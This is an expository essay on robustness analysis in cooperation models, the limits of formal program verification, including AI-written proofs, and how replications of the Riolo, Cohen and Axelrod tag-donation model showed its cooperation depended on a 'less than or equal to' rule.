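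The gain depends on how plausible the rival explanation was. Suppose a researcher gives probability 0.5 to the mechanism, 0.3 to the order in which the program updates its agents, and 0.2 to some other artefact. A program with a different update order also produces cooperation, as both the mechanism and the other artefact would predict. The probability of the mechanism rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If the update order had started at 0.01 and other artefacts at 0.49, it would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.505.

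### Recent objections and replies

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many comparisons of models. Molecules in real water can explain what Brown saw, but the fact that a treatment would stop a real epidemic does not by itself explain why it stops a simulated one. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for this question, and not merely by luck.

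Harris then considers two models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system. If a researcher thinks the difference matters, at most one of the models can be adequate except by luck, so the favoured explanation has probability zero. If the researcher thinks the difference does not matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree. Harris concludes that a researcher who is unsure whether the difference matters cannot use Schupbach's account either.

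The last step looks mistaken. The two models should agree if the difference between them is harmless and both are adequate, but not if the first model's assumption created its result. An unsure researcher gives some probability to each hypothesis, and their differing predictions are what Schupbach requires. Harris is still right that agreement between simulations is far from evidence about the world.

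Harris also describes another way agreement could be evidence. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which person. As more people independently name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is among them. Similarly, testing more models could make it more likely that at least one is adequate, which would bring researchers closer to the one case in which Orzack and Sober accept the inference. This works only if the models cover the plausible possibilities well, which is hard to judge. In the detective's case, questioning more people would not help if everyone in the room had agreed to give the same answer.

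Orzack and Sober returned to the subject in 2025 with Brian McLoone, raising a new objection that Lehtinen summarises and replies to in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. The objection is that whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from another derivation.

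Lehtinen answers that real researchers are not ideal reasoners and often do not know which assumptions a result needs. Similarly, a program and its sequence of random numbers completely determine the outcome of a simulation, but people still have to run the program to find out what happens.

Lehtinen proposes two rules for such researchers. If they derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should be more confident that it depends on those assumptions. If they derive it without a particular assumption, they should reduce their confidence that it depends on that one, usually to zero. They gain more if they had seriously suspected the assumption they dropped, and almost nothing if they already thought it harmless. Lehtinen claims only that robustness increases confidence, not that it makes confidence high.

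Lehtinen also objects that Schupbach requires the next success to be almost certain, which would limit the account to changes that researchers already expect to make no difference. But Schupbach requires near-certainty only if the favoured explanation is correct. In the update-order example, the researcher expected the new program to cooperate with probability 0.7, so the success was informative.

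### Choosing variants

Before writing another variant, a researcher should therefore list what the successful ones have in common and ask which of those features could have produced the result. Suppose three variants share a suspicious feature and belief stands at 0.77. A fourth variant with the same feature adds nothing. Now suppose a variant replaces that feature, and an artefact would pass it with probability only 0.05. If this variant succeeded, belief would rise to about 0.985. That is higher than it would have been if the first test had been followed by two more independent tests of the original kind.

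For SLACER, an obvious rule to test is that nodes copy others on a tie, which lets the network escape universal defection. Testing a version in which nodes copy only those with higher payoffs would be more informative than testing another network size.

Changing several features at once can save time, but it makes the outcome harder to interpret. If the result survives, it did not need any of the old features, but one of the new ones might be producing it. If the result disappears, the researcher has to undo the changes one at a time to find out why. Harris cites Ryan O'Loughlin's related complaint that climate models differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say which rival explanation their agreement rules out.

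Some variants should remove the mechanism itself. Lehtinen's example is climate models run without the added carbon dioxide. They typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which supports the view that carbon dioxide causes the warming in the full models. A researcher studying tags could likewise shuffle everyone's tags before each interaction. If cooperation continued, something else would be sustaining it, such as a rule that forces some agents to help, as in the tag-donation model.

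The researcher also has to report the variants that failed. Suppose a team tries ten independent variants and publishes three that worked. If the result is an artefact and each variant passes with probability 0.3, the team will find at least three successes about 62% of the time. A reader who knows how the team chose the three should raise their belief that the result is real only from 0.5 to about 0.62. If the team had named the three variants in advance and all had passed, that belief would have risen to 0.97.

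## What a proof from the specification leaves out

If a designer proves that a program meets its specification, the program has every property the specification demands, however its author filled in the unstated details. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much they can infer about the running system from such a proof. The disagreement matters more now because AI has made these proofs much easier to produce.

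### The debate of 1979 to 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, explained it to colleagues, looked for mistakes and used the result in their own work. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they saw little reason to trust them. They added that the specification of a real system is also long and complicated, and that even a small change to the program may require a new proof.

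Leslie Lamport, who worked on proofs about concurrent programs, replied in a letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that an election can't settle which. Today people usually settle the question with a proof checker, a small program that examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) applies this to AI in *Prediction*. A language model may write nonsense, but the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

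If a checker verifies the proof, people don't have to read it, but someone still has to read the statement it proves and judge whether that statement is what they wanted.

Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that every model of the world leaves something out, while a system built on the model has to act in the whole world. In October 1960, the American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. The specification of such a program describes what it should do in terms of the model it works with. If that model contains missiles and aircraft but no moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise the alarm. A proof only compares the program with the specification, so it can't reveal that both leave out the moon.

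*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) argues that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, because programs run on physical machines. "Add 1 to x" has a certain effect on an abstract machine by definition. On a real computer, it has that effect only if the circuits work, which people can find out only by testing.

Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, protested in a joint letter in 1989 that people who work on verification already knew their theorems concern mathematical models of machines. Fetzer was right about the logic, but his point applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, and engineers have good reasons to keep calculating. Smith's point is more troubling for cooperation mechanisms, because a model of how thousands of strangers will behave is likely to be wrong somewhere, while processors rarely make arithmetic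 errors.

### From goals to use

Edmonds and Bryson make a similar argument about the whole process of turning an idea into a working system. The goals have to suit the place where the system will run, a system that meets the specification has to achieve those goals, and the program has to follow the specification in practice. If each of these holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A perfect proof that the program follows its specification raises this only to 0.81.

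Edmonds and Bryson also describe a dilemma about how detailed the specification should be. "Most nodes will cooperate" is close to what the operator of a file-sharing network wants, but it is hard to prove of any program. SLACER's four-step loop is much easier to check code against, but nobody can tell from that specification whether following the loop produces cooperation. Edmonds and Bryson say that each level added in between brings more uncertainty. That is true when the steps between levels are informal, but not when each step has its own proof, as in some of the best-known verification projects.

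Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. People change what they do once a system is in use, so introducing it can make its goals out of date, even if the specification was right on the day the system started. For example, a system that identifies fraud leads fraudsters to try other kinds of fraud.

The file-sharing system BitTorrent encourages cooperation by having each user's program upload mainly to those who upload to it. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek et al., 2007) describes a modified program, BitTyrant, that chooses its partners and upload speeds to get as much as possible in return for what it gives. It improved performance by a median of 70% for a user with a 1-megabit connection. A proof that the standard program follows its specification would not have prevented this, because BitTyrant users don't run the standard program.

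### Where the bugs were

Studies of verified software can show how much these gaps matter. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
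| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol code | 0 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. For example, Chapar's proof of consistency was valid, but it assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice. Real networks sometimes do, and this could break Chapar's consistency.

Results for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, are more favourable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. In CompCert, they found errors only in unverified parts. After its developers fixed those, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

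*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found the same pattern in later bugs. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the instructions for the processor. It also reports that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

So the proofs did what they were supposed to do in both studies. The difference probably comes from the environments the systems run in. A compiler translates programs from one language to another, and detailed manuals describe both. A distributed system depends on networks that lose and repeat messages and on computers that crash halfway through a task. An open cooperation mechanism has all these problems, and its users may also want to exploit it.

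A more recent test involved lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and asked another AI agent to attack it. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs outside the proofs:

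- A 156-byte file can claim to contain several exabytes of data. The part of lean-zip that opens archives believes the claim, asks for that much memory and crashes. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The software that runs Lean programs reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes of data. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum exceeds the largest number the computer can represent and wraps around to 23, so the data can overflow into other memory. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

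One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send any file.

Specifications can contain mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined verified C code from Amazon Web Services and found non-trivial bugs in the specifications. In one case, a simplified stand-in for part of the program hid an error. A check can also pass vacuously if no run of the program reaches it. Similarly, "If 60% of nodes are honest, cooperation will recover" is true of any model in which the share of honest nodes never reaches 60%.

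A system can fail even when every verified or audited part works. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, by compromising the operations around the blockchain. According to Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, every audited component on the blockchain performed exactly as specified.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the main practical objection to verification was how much work it took. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

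Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude turned each test into a formal claim about every possible input and wrote a proof. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

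EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

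The work took a few weeks. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with about 600,000 lines in a typical proof. Claude also found and patched bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

This largely removes two of the objections from 1979. Nobody needs to read 600,000 lines if a checker has accepted them, and if a program changes, an AI can write another proof. Designers could also prove properties of several implementation variants instead of one.

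The specifications were unusually easy to obtain, though. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and the fuzz tests already existed. A cooperation mechanism has no equally obvious specification, because people have to decide how much cooperation is enough, for how long, and among whom. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it behaves that way, and that designers can't foresee everything real users will do.

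AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that automatically writes and checks formal specifications of existing systems. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. More than 99% of the properties it generated were safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. "Cooperation never collapses" is a safety property, but it is false of a fallible mechanism. The designer needs claims about how often cooperation collapses and how soon it recovers, but tools like this have so far focused on other kinds of properties.

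People also have to make sure that the formal statements match the running code. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model gave a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the code all agree, so someone has to check the formal statements by hand. De Millo and colleagues wanted a community of readers for proofs. Such a community still has work to do, but it should now mostly read the specifications.

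### What specifications of cooperation omit

A specification of a cooperation mechanism often leaves out who may join. Suppose a designer proves that the two-state population cooperates 75% of the time. The network then becomes popular and attracts free riders, who raise the probability of collapse from 0.01 to 0.03, the same as the probability of recovery, so cooperation falls to 50%. The theorem is still true of the closed population it describes, but it no longer applies to the network.

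Specifications also often omit whether the participants follow the rules. Griffiths found that a few permanent cheaters can do great damage, so the specification has to define what programs other than the official one may do.

A specification can also leave out details about the order of events. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examined ZooKeeper, a service many companies use to coordinate their computers, and found six severe bugs. Five were undetectable with the original specification, which left out how some operations happen in several steps and overlap with others. A more detailed specification exposed those five.

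SLACER could have a similar problem. In a simulation, a node can compare payoffs and copy another node's strategy in one step, but on a real network this may take several messages. If a cooperator reports a high payoff and then mutates into a defector before sending its strategy, the other node will copy defection because cooperation had earned a high payoff. It isn't clear from the published loop whether this can happen. Even within a simulation, the order in which agents update can change how much they cooperate. Some formal languages can't express such problems. In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*, Edmonds complains that most logics of agents' goals and actions have no explicit representation of time.

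Engineers can look for these mismatches by recording what a real system does and checking whether the specification allows that sequence of events. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) calls this trace validation. The technique found bugs in the code that verifying the specification alone could not. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, about verifying a blockchain, warns that a proof can miss errors when the code diverges from the model.

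Designers can also put some of the missing facts into the theorem as ranges. Suppose the probability of collapse never exceeds 0.03 and the probability of recovery never falls below 0.03. If the population is cooperating with probability p in one generation, then in the next it cooperates with probability at least

0.97p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.03 + 0.94p.

Repeating this step brings the lower bound to 50%, whatever the starting state. The bound holds even if users change their behaviour in response to earlier events, as long as both probabilities stay within their limits. So a proof can allow for adaptation, though this is easy to overlook in light of Edmonds and Bryson's argument.

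The operator still has to find out whether real users stay within those limits. If the probability of collapse per generation is constant, then after 99 cooperative generations without a collapse, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 0.03. But those generations are much weaker evidence about the next 99 if users are still learning how to exploit the network, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't change that.

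## Cooperation by similarity: a result that depended on one comparison

The tag-donation model that Griffiths tested with cheaters was already controversial because of a detail in its rules. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) reported high levels of cooperation at many settings. Other researchers rebuilt the model and got nearly the same results at most of those settings. But when they changed "less than or equal to" to "less than" in one rule, cooperation disappeared at every setting.

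### How the model works

Riolo and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would help strangers whom they would probably never meet again, with no memory of past encounters and no information about anyone's reputation. Each of their 100 agents has a tag, which is a number from 0 to 1, and a tolerance, which is zero or more. Both start at random. Every generation has three steps:

1. Each agent meets a few others chosen at random and can donate to each of them. It donates if the difference between the two tags is no larger than its own tolerance. A donation costs the donor 0.1 and gives the recipient 1.
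2. Each agent compares its total score with that of another agent chosen at random. Whichever scored higher leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance.
3. Each offspring has a 10% chance of getting a new random tag. It also has a 10% chance of a random change in tolerance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the change would make the tolerance negative, the program sets it to zero.

For example, an agent with tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.03 helps an agent with tag 0.42. If the second agent's tolerance is 0.01, it doesn't help in return.

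In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe, agents donated in about 67% of meetings at first, because the average tolerance was about 0.5. Less tolerant agents did better because they received help from tolerant agents and gave less themselves. By generation 70 the average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 and the donation rate to 43%. Then a few agents that happened to have similar tags began to prosper by helping one another, and their descendants soon made up 75–80% of the population.

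Tolerance in such a group slowly drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to attract help but whose tolerance is so low that it gives little back. Its descendants take over and help one another because they all inherited its tag. This happened at generations 226 and 356, and each time the donation rate dropped and then recovered.

### What the published settings tested

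Riolo and colleagues ran each setting 30 times for 30,000 generations. The average donation rate was 2.1% with one meeting, or "pairing", per agent in each generation, 4.3% with two, 73.6% with three and 79.2% with ten. The rate with ten pairings is close to the maximum. A tenth of the agents get new tags every generation, so at most about 90% can share a tag, and only about 81% (0.9²) of meetings can be between two agents that share it.

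They also varied the cost of donating, with three pairings throughout.

| Cost of a donation | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73.7% |
| 0.1 | 73.6% |
| 0.2 | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% |
| 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% |

Raising the cost of a donation from 0.05 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but this follows from the arithmetic of the model, so it is not strong evidence of robustness. An agent with three pairings donates at most three times per generation. If each donation costs less than 1/3, three donations cost less than the benefit of receiving one. The agent that received more donations therefore always scores higher, and if two agents received the same number, the one that gave fewer scores higher. Below 1/3, the exact cost never affects who wins a comparison, and the size of the winner's lead has no effect on reproduction.

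The first four rows therefore describe the same random process and differ only by chance. Cooperation starts to fall at a cost of 0.4, the first value tested above 1/3.

### Two new programs and a missing rule

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model as two independent programs. With two pairings, both programs gave a donation rate of 42.6%, about ten times the published figure. Both were within half a percentage point of the published results when there were three or more pairings.

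The new programs agreed with each other, so the most likely explanation was a gap in the published description. Edmonds and Hales traced the difference to step 2, in which the agent with the higher score reproduces. The description doesn't specify what happens if the scores are equal, so Edmonds and Hales tried three rules for ties.

| Pairings | Published result | Ties settled at random | Current agent wins ties | Other agent wins ties |
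|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

The published results match the rule under which the current agent wins. The 2001 article points to this rule in a remark in brackets, which says that reproduction can also be interpreted as learning, with each agent copying another only if the other's score is higher.

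When donations are rare, most agents score zero, so it matters how ties are broken. If ties are broken at random, some tags get copied by luck, and eventually several agents share a tag and start helping one another. Tags can't spread by luck if the current agent wins every tie. SLACER nodes escape universal defection in a similar way to agents whose ties are broken at random.

A cost of 0.5 creates extra ties, because giving two donations exactly cancels receiving one. These ties are probably part of why the first new program's result differed from the original's at that cost (45.9% against 24.7%) but nearly matched it at 0.4 (61.0% against 60.1%).

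Whether the first rebuilding succeeded depends on the standard. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes three: identical numbers, statistically similar results, and the same qualitative relationships between inputs and outputs. The new programs met the weakest standard immediately, since donation rose with the number of pairings in all of them, but checking only that standard would not have revealed the missing rule.

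The discovery did little to weaken the main claim. The tie rule affects where cooperation begins and partly explains the sudden jump between two and three pairings in the original results. But with three or more pairings, every version cooperated, and settling ties at random made the mechanism look better, if anything.

### "Less than" instead of "less than or equal to"

Edmonds and Hales then let agents donate only if the difference in tags was strictly less than the donor's tolerance. They reran all 13 published combinations of pairings and cost, and the donation rate was 0.0% in every one.

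The change matters because copying produces agents with identical tags, and step 3 produces tolerances of exactly zero. Otherwise it would have almost no effect, since two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range almost never differ by exactly a given amount. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance still donates to agents with its own tag, because a difference of zero is no larger than zero. Under the strict rule, it donates to nobody, which allows free riders within a group.

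Agents with zero tolerance would arise often. If an agent's tolerance is 0.01, about 16% of random changes would reduce it to zero. Among 100 agents with that tolerance, ten get a change each generation, so one or two drop to zero.

We can estimate how common agents with zero tolerance were under the original rules from figures in Traulsen and Schuster's *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*. When Traulsen and Schuster repeated the simulations, 50.0% of the random changes raised an agent's tolerance and 39.8% lowered it. The other 10.2% must have affected agents already at zero, whose tolerance could not fall further. Since upward and downward changes are equally likely, this implies that about a fifth of the agents had zero tolerance. These agents helped others with the same tag only because the rule used "less than or equal to" rather than "less than".

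Traulsen and Schuster also found that the limit at zero causes the repeated rise and fall of tolerance. The limit blocks some downward changes, so the average change is a slight increase of 0.00013. This gradually makes a successful group more tolerant, until less tolerant agents can exploit it. In their simplified version with two tags and two levels of tolerance, the cycles stop without this upward drift, and one tag takes over permanently. The seemingly minor line of code that sets negative tolerances to zero also helps to keep free riders out.

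Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, define an artefact as a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly considers irrelevant. This definition fits the case well, at least if the result is that similarity sustains cooperation.

### Similar tags or identical tags?

To find out whether the agents needed tolerance, Edmonds and Hales fixed it at zero for everyone and restored the original comparison. Agents could now help only those with exactly the same tag. With ties settled at random, the donation rate with three pairings was 75.3%, slightly higher than with tolerance. With two pairings it rose from 42.6% to 65.4%. They had also found that almost no donations in the ordinary model went to agents with a different tag.

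Under the original tie rule, by contrast, agents with tolerance fixed at zero donated in 0.0% of meetings with up to six pairings, and in only 7.6% with ten. If every tag is different, no agent scores, so every comparison is a tie and every agent keeps its own tag. Groups therefore rarely form. In the original program, tolerance helped the first groups form. Once they had formed, their members shared identical tags.

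In another test, Edmonds and Hales added a very small random change to every tag an agent passed on, so relatives had similar but rarely identical tags. Cooperation should have survived this if similarity were enough, but the donation rate for three pairings fell to 4.0% with random tie-breaking and to 1.5% under the original tie rule. It never exceeded 16.2% for any number of pairings in their tables.

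The size of the noise relative to the agents' tolerances, which averaged only about 0.005 in these runs, doesn't fully explain the result, because tolerance was free to evolve. If more tolerant agents had done better, tolerance would have increased until it covered the noise. It didn't, most likely because an agent with zero tolerance could now receive help from its relatives without having to return it.

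Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to others with sufficiently similar inherited tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity. Edmonds and Hales replaced this with a narrower claim, that "compulsory donation to others who have identical heritable tags" can establish cooperation where groups with the same tag can copy themselves exactly. This is still a possible mechanism for cooperation, but it is much less relevant to people, who can refuse to help someone who shares their accent or school tie.

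### Refusing to help one's own group

A year earlier, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) had reached much the same conclusion by a different method in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* They let tolerance fall just below zero, to −0.000001. An agent with negative tolerance donates to nobody, but almost any upward change makes it a potential donor again. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, the average donation rate was 1.48%, compared with 73.6% in the original.

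They pointed out that agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and concluded that cooperation based on similarity was a rule built into the model and could not be inferred from it.

Riolo and colleagues replied on the same page of the journal. They had reproduced the collapse and agreed that agents in their own model always donate to agents with identical tags. But they had also built a general version that included both models as extremes. They wrote that similarity could still lead to cooperation if mutation produced "never donate" agents less often, and reported that cooperation also emerged when a separate yes-or-no trait determined whether an agent ever donated.

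They mainly argued that critics had confused the stability of one group with the level of cooperation across the population. That distinction is sound, as the two-state population showed. It also makes it reasonable to vary how often "never donate" mutants appear, since they appear very often in Roberts and Sherratt's version.

Riolo and colleagues also argued that they hadn't built cooperation into the model, since cooperation fails when there are few pairings or donors give up too much. "Built in" is too strong, because forcing agents with the same tag to donate to each other doesn't guarantee that many agents will share a tag. But at the settings that had given 73.6%, cooperation did depend on the compulsion. The reply also gave no donation rates for the general version. Readers had to ask Riolo for the details, so they couldn't tell from the article how rare the free-riding mutants had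 to be.

### Four kinds of cheater

Shutters and Hales tested this more systematically in 2013, using a model whose code is now public as *The emergence of tag-mediated altruism in structured societies* (Shutters and Hales, 2023). They compared four definitions of a cheater:

- Ultraweak cheaters have zero tolerance but must still help agents with identical tags, as in the 2001 model.
- Weak cheaters can have slightly negative tolerance and refuse everyone, as in Roberts and Sherratt's version.
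- Medium cheaters have a separate switch that turns off all donation. Mutation can turn it back on.
- Strong cheaters have the same switch, but once it is off, neither they nor their descendants can turn it back on.

They also placed the agents in a ring and varied how far away an agent's partners could be. All the settings in this table have 100 agents, three pairings, a cost of 0.1 and random tie-breaking.

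| Partners available | Mutation rate | Ultraweak | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population (2001 settings) | 0.1 | 73.8% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| 20 nearest | 0.01 | 97.3% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 20 nearest | 0.001 | 99.8% | 48.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 nearest | 0.01 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

The column for weak cheaters gives some support to the reply by Riolo and colleagues. Lowering the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes "never donate" mutants rarer, and donation rises from 16.9% to 48.5%. Limiting possible partners to two has an even larger effect. Spector and Klein had already found in 2006 that small neighbourhoods could restore cooperation in Roberts and Sherratt's version.

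The results for medium cheaters are harder to reconcile with the reply. The medium cheaters' switch is the kind of yes-or-no trait that Riolo and colleagues said cooperation could survive, but Shutters and Hales got only 1.6% at the original settings. Their highest reported rate was 19.4%, for agents with two neighbours and ten pairings. Shutters and Hales call the discrepancy puzzling, and without details of the earlier experiments it is impossible to say what caused it.

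The condition that Traulsen and Nowak derived suggests why these rates are so low. In the program, the switch and the tag mutate separately. At a mutation rate of 0.01, only one switch mutation in 100 comes with a new tag, so the benefit of a donation would have to be about 199 times its cost for cooperators to be in the majority. The actual ratio is 10. The condition assumes weak selection and very rare mutation, so 199 is only a rough guide here, but it is far above 10.

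The zeros for strong cheaters are easier to explain. Donors can become non-donors but not the reverse, so a finite population is certain to lose its last donor eventually, whatever the rules about tags. This is the two-state population with the probability of recovery set to zero. The informative result is how quickly strong cheaters took over, usually within 10 to 20 generations. A one-way switch is still a reasonable model of some threats. Shutters and Hales had in mind species that exploit another species, such as birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A program written solely to download files would be similar.

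### Which changes tested the explanation

Riolo and colleagues found donation rates above 73% at eight of their 13 settings. Four of the eight repeated the same test at different costs. The other four used more pairings and showed that the result didn't need exactly three pairings. But in all eight, agents had to help others with identical tags, so neither these settings nor thousands more like them could show whether similarity was responsible.

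With "less than or equal to", cooperation was robust across a range of parameters. With the strict comparison, "less than", cooperation was absent at all 13 settings, which is an even more robust result. Varying parameters can establish how each version behaves, but not which version represents the system of interest.

The agreement between the two independent programs made a coding error in either of them less likely and exposed the missing tie rule. But the original description had stated the tolerance rule correctly, so both programs reproduced it and its consequences. Even a perfect match with the published results would not have tested how those results were interpreted. Edmonds and Hales write in their abstract that the case shows people can't trust simulation results that nobody has independently replicated. That seems right, but faithful replication would not have been enough here.

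Removing compulsory help between agents with identical tags did test the explanation. Cooperation collapsed, as it should have if the compulsion had sustained it. If similarity had sustained it, the removal should have done limited damage. Schupbach recommends this kind of variant.

The strict comparison, the noisy tags and the negative tolerances all remove the same protection against free riders, so their evidence can't be multiplied together as if they were independent refutations. The same is true of successes that share an assumption. The three changes establish very firmly that the 2001 result needed this protection, but they are much weaker evidence that tags can't support cooperation in any other way.

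### Tags that can survive defectors

Some models had allowed defection within a group from the start. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one that Hales published in 2000, in which agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with others that have the same tag. Average cooperation stays high even though agents can defect. SLAC developed from this work and also lets nodes defect against their own neighbours, so it avoids the flaw in the 2001 model.

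Other models produce cooperation by limiting who meets whom. Hammond and Axelrod (2006) found that a bias towards helping similar agents did not become widespread unless the population was "viscous", meaning that offspring stay near their parents. Axelrod also co-wrote the 2001 article, which used a population without this structure.

The amount of helping also depends on how closely tag and behaviour are linked. *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations* summarises a 2006 model by Jansen and van Baalen in which agents live on a grid and have one gene for their tag and another for their behaviour. If offspring nearly always inherit the two together, few tags survive and agents rarely help each other. A somewhat looser link lets many tags coexist and raises helping to high levels, but a link that is too loose does not.

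Agents may also be able to search for a partner. In *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, Scott, Grafen and West (2022) study animals that use inherited tags to recognise relatives. Crozier's paradox is that animals with common tags find more partners who recognise them, so they get more help and their tags become more common still. Eventually every animal has the same tag, and the tag can no longer distinguish relatives from others.

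In their model, an animal that meets a partner with a different tag can leave and look for another partner, so animals with rare tags get as much help as anyone else. Rare tags are also better evidence of kinship, since two animals that share one have probably inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Defectors do best among animals with common tags, where unrelated animals often match by chance. Rare tags therefore have an advantage, which keeps many tags in circulation.

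Scott and colleagues find that selection favours helping animals with the same tag if

R₁b − c − (b − c)R₂ > 0,

where R₁ is relatedness to partners with the same tag and R₂ is relatedness to the animals that one's offspring displace. With b = 0.3, c = 0.1 and R₂ = 0.1, for example, R₁ must be above 0.4. If searching is free and unlimited, enough tags survive for recognition to work wherever this condition holds. The range shrinks as searching becomes more costly or less likely to succeed.

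Recent work on tags usually includes unconditional defectors. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) simulate agents on a grid where some sites are permanently empty. Agents may help everyone, nobody, only those with the same tag or only those with a different one. They play the Snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector, so cooperation is easier to sustain than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With many tags, low costs and empty sites that were not too tightly clustered, agents that helped everyone regardless of tag came to dominate, at the expense of those that helped only others with their own tag.

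## Two more cooperation results rebuilt with changed details

Like the tag-donation model, two other influential models of cooperation depended on details that had looked unimportant. One represents neighbours on a grid, and the other represents people who punish rule-breakers. When researchers rebuilt them and changed those details, cooperation vanished in both. A third model, of cooperation within ethnic groups, held up much better, although researchers needed several attempts to match its original results.

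### Cooperation on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the grid model in 1992. Each cell of a square grid holds a player that either always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets b points from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. In each generation, every player adds up its points from games against its eight neighbours and itself. All players then update at the same time, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

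Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) report in *Robustness and fragility* that when b = 1.85, about 32% of players cooperate in the long run from most starting arrangements. Individual players keep switching, but the overall share hardly changes.

A large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators shows why neither side wins. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators and scores 5 × 1.85 = 9.25. This is more than the 9 scored by a cooperator with only cooperators around it, so defection spreads outwards from the corners. A defector in the middle of a straight edge touches only three cooperators and scores 5.55, while the cooperators facing it score 6, so the defectors along the edge switch to cooperation.

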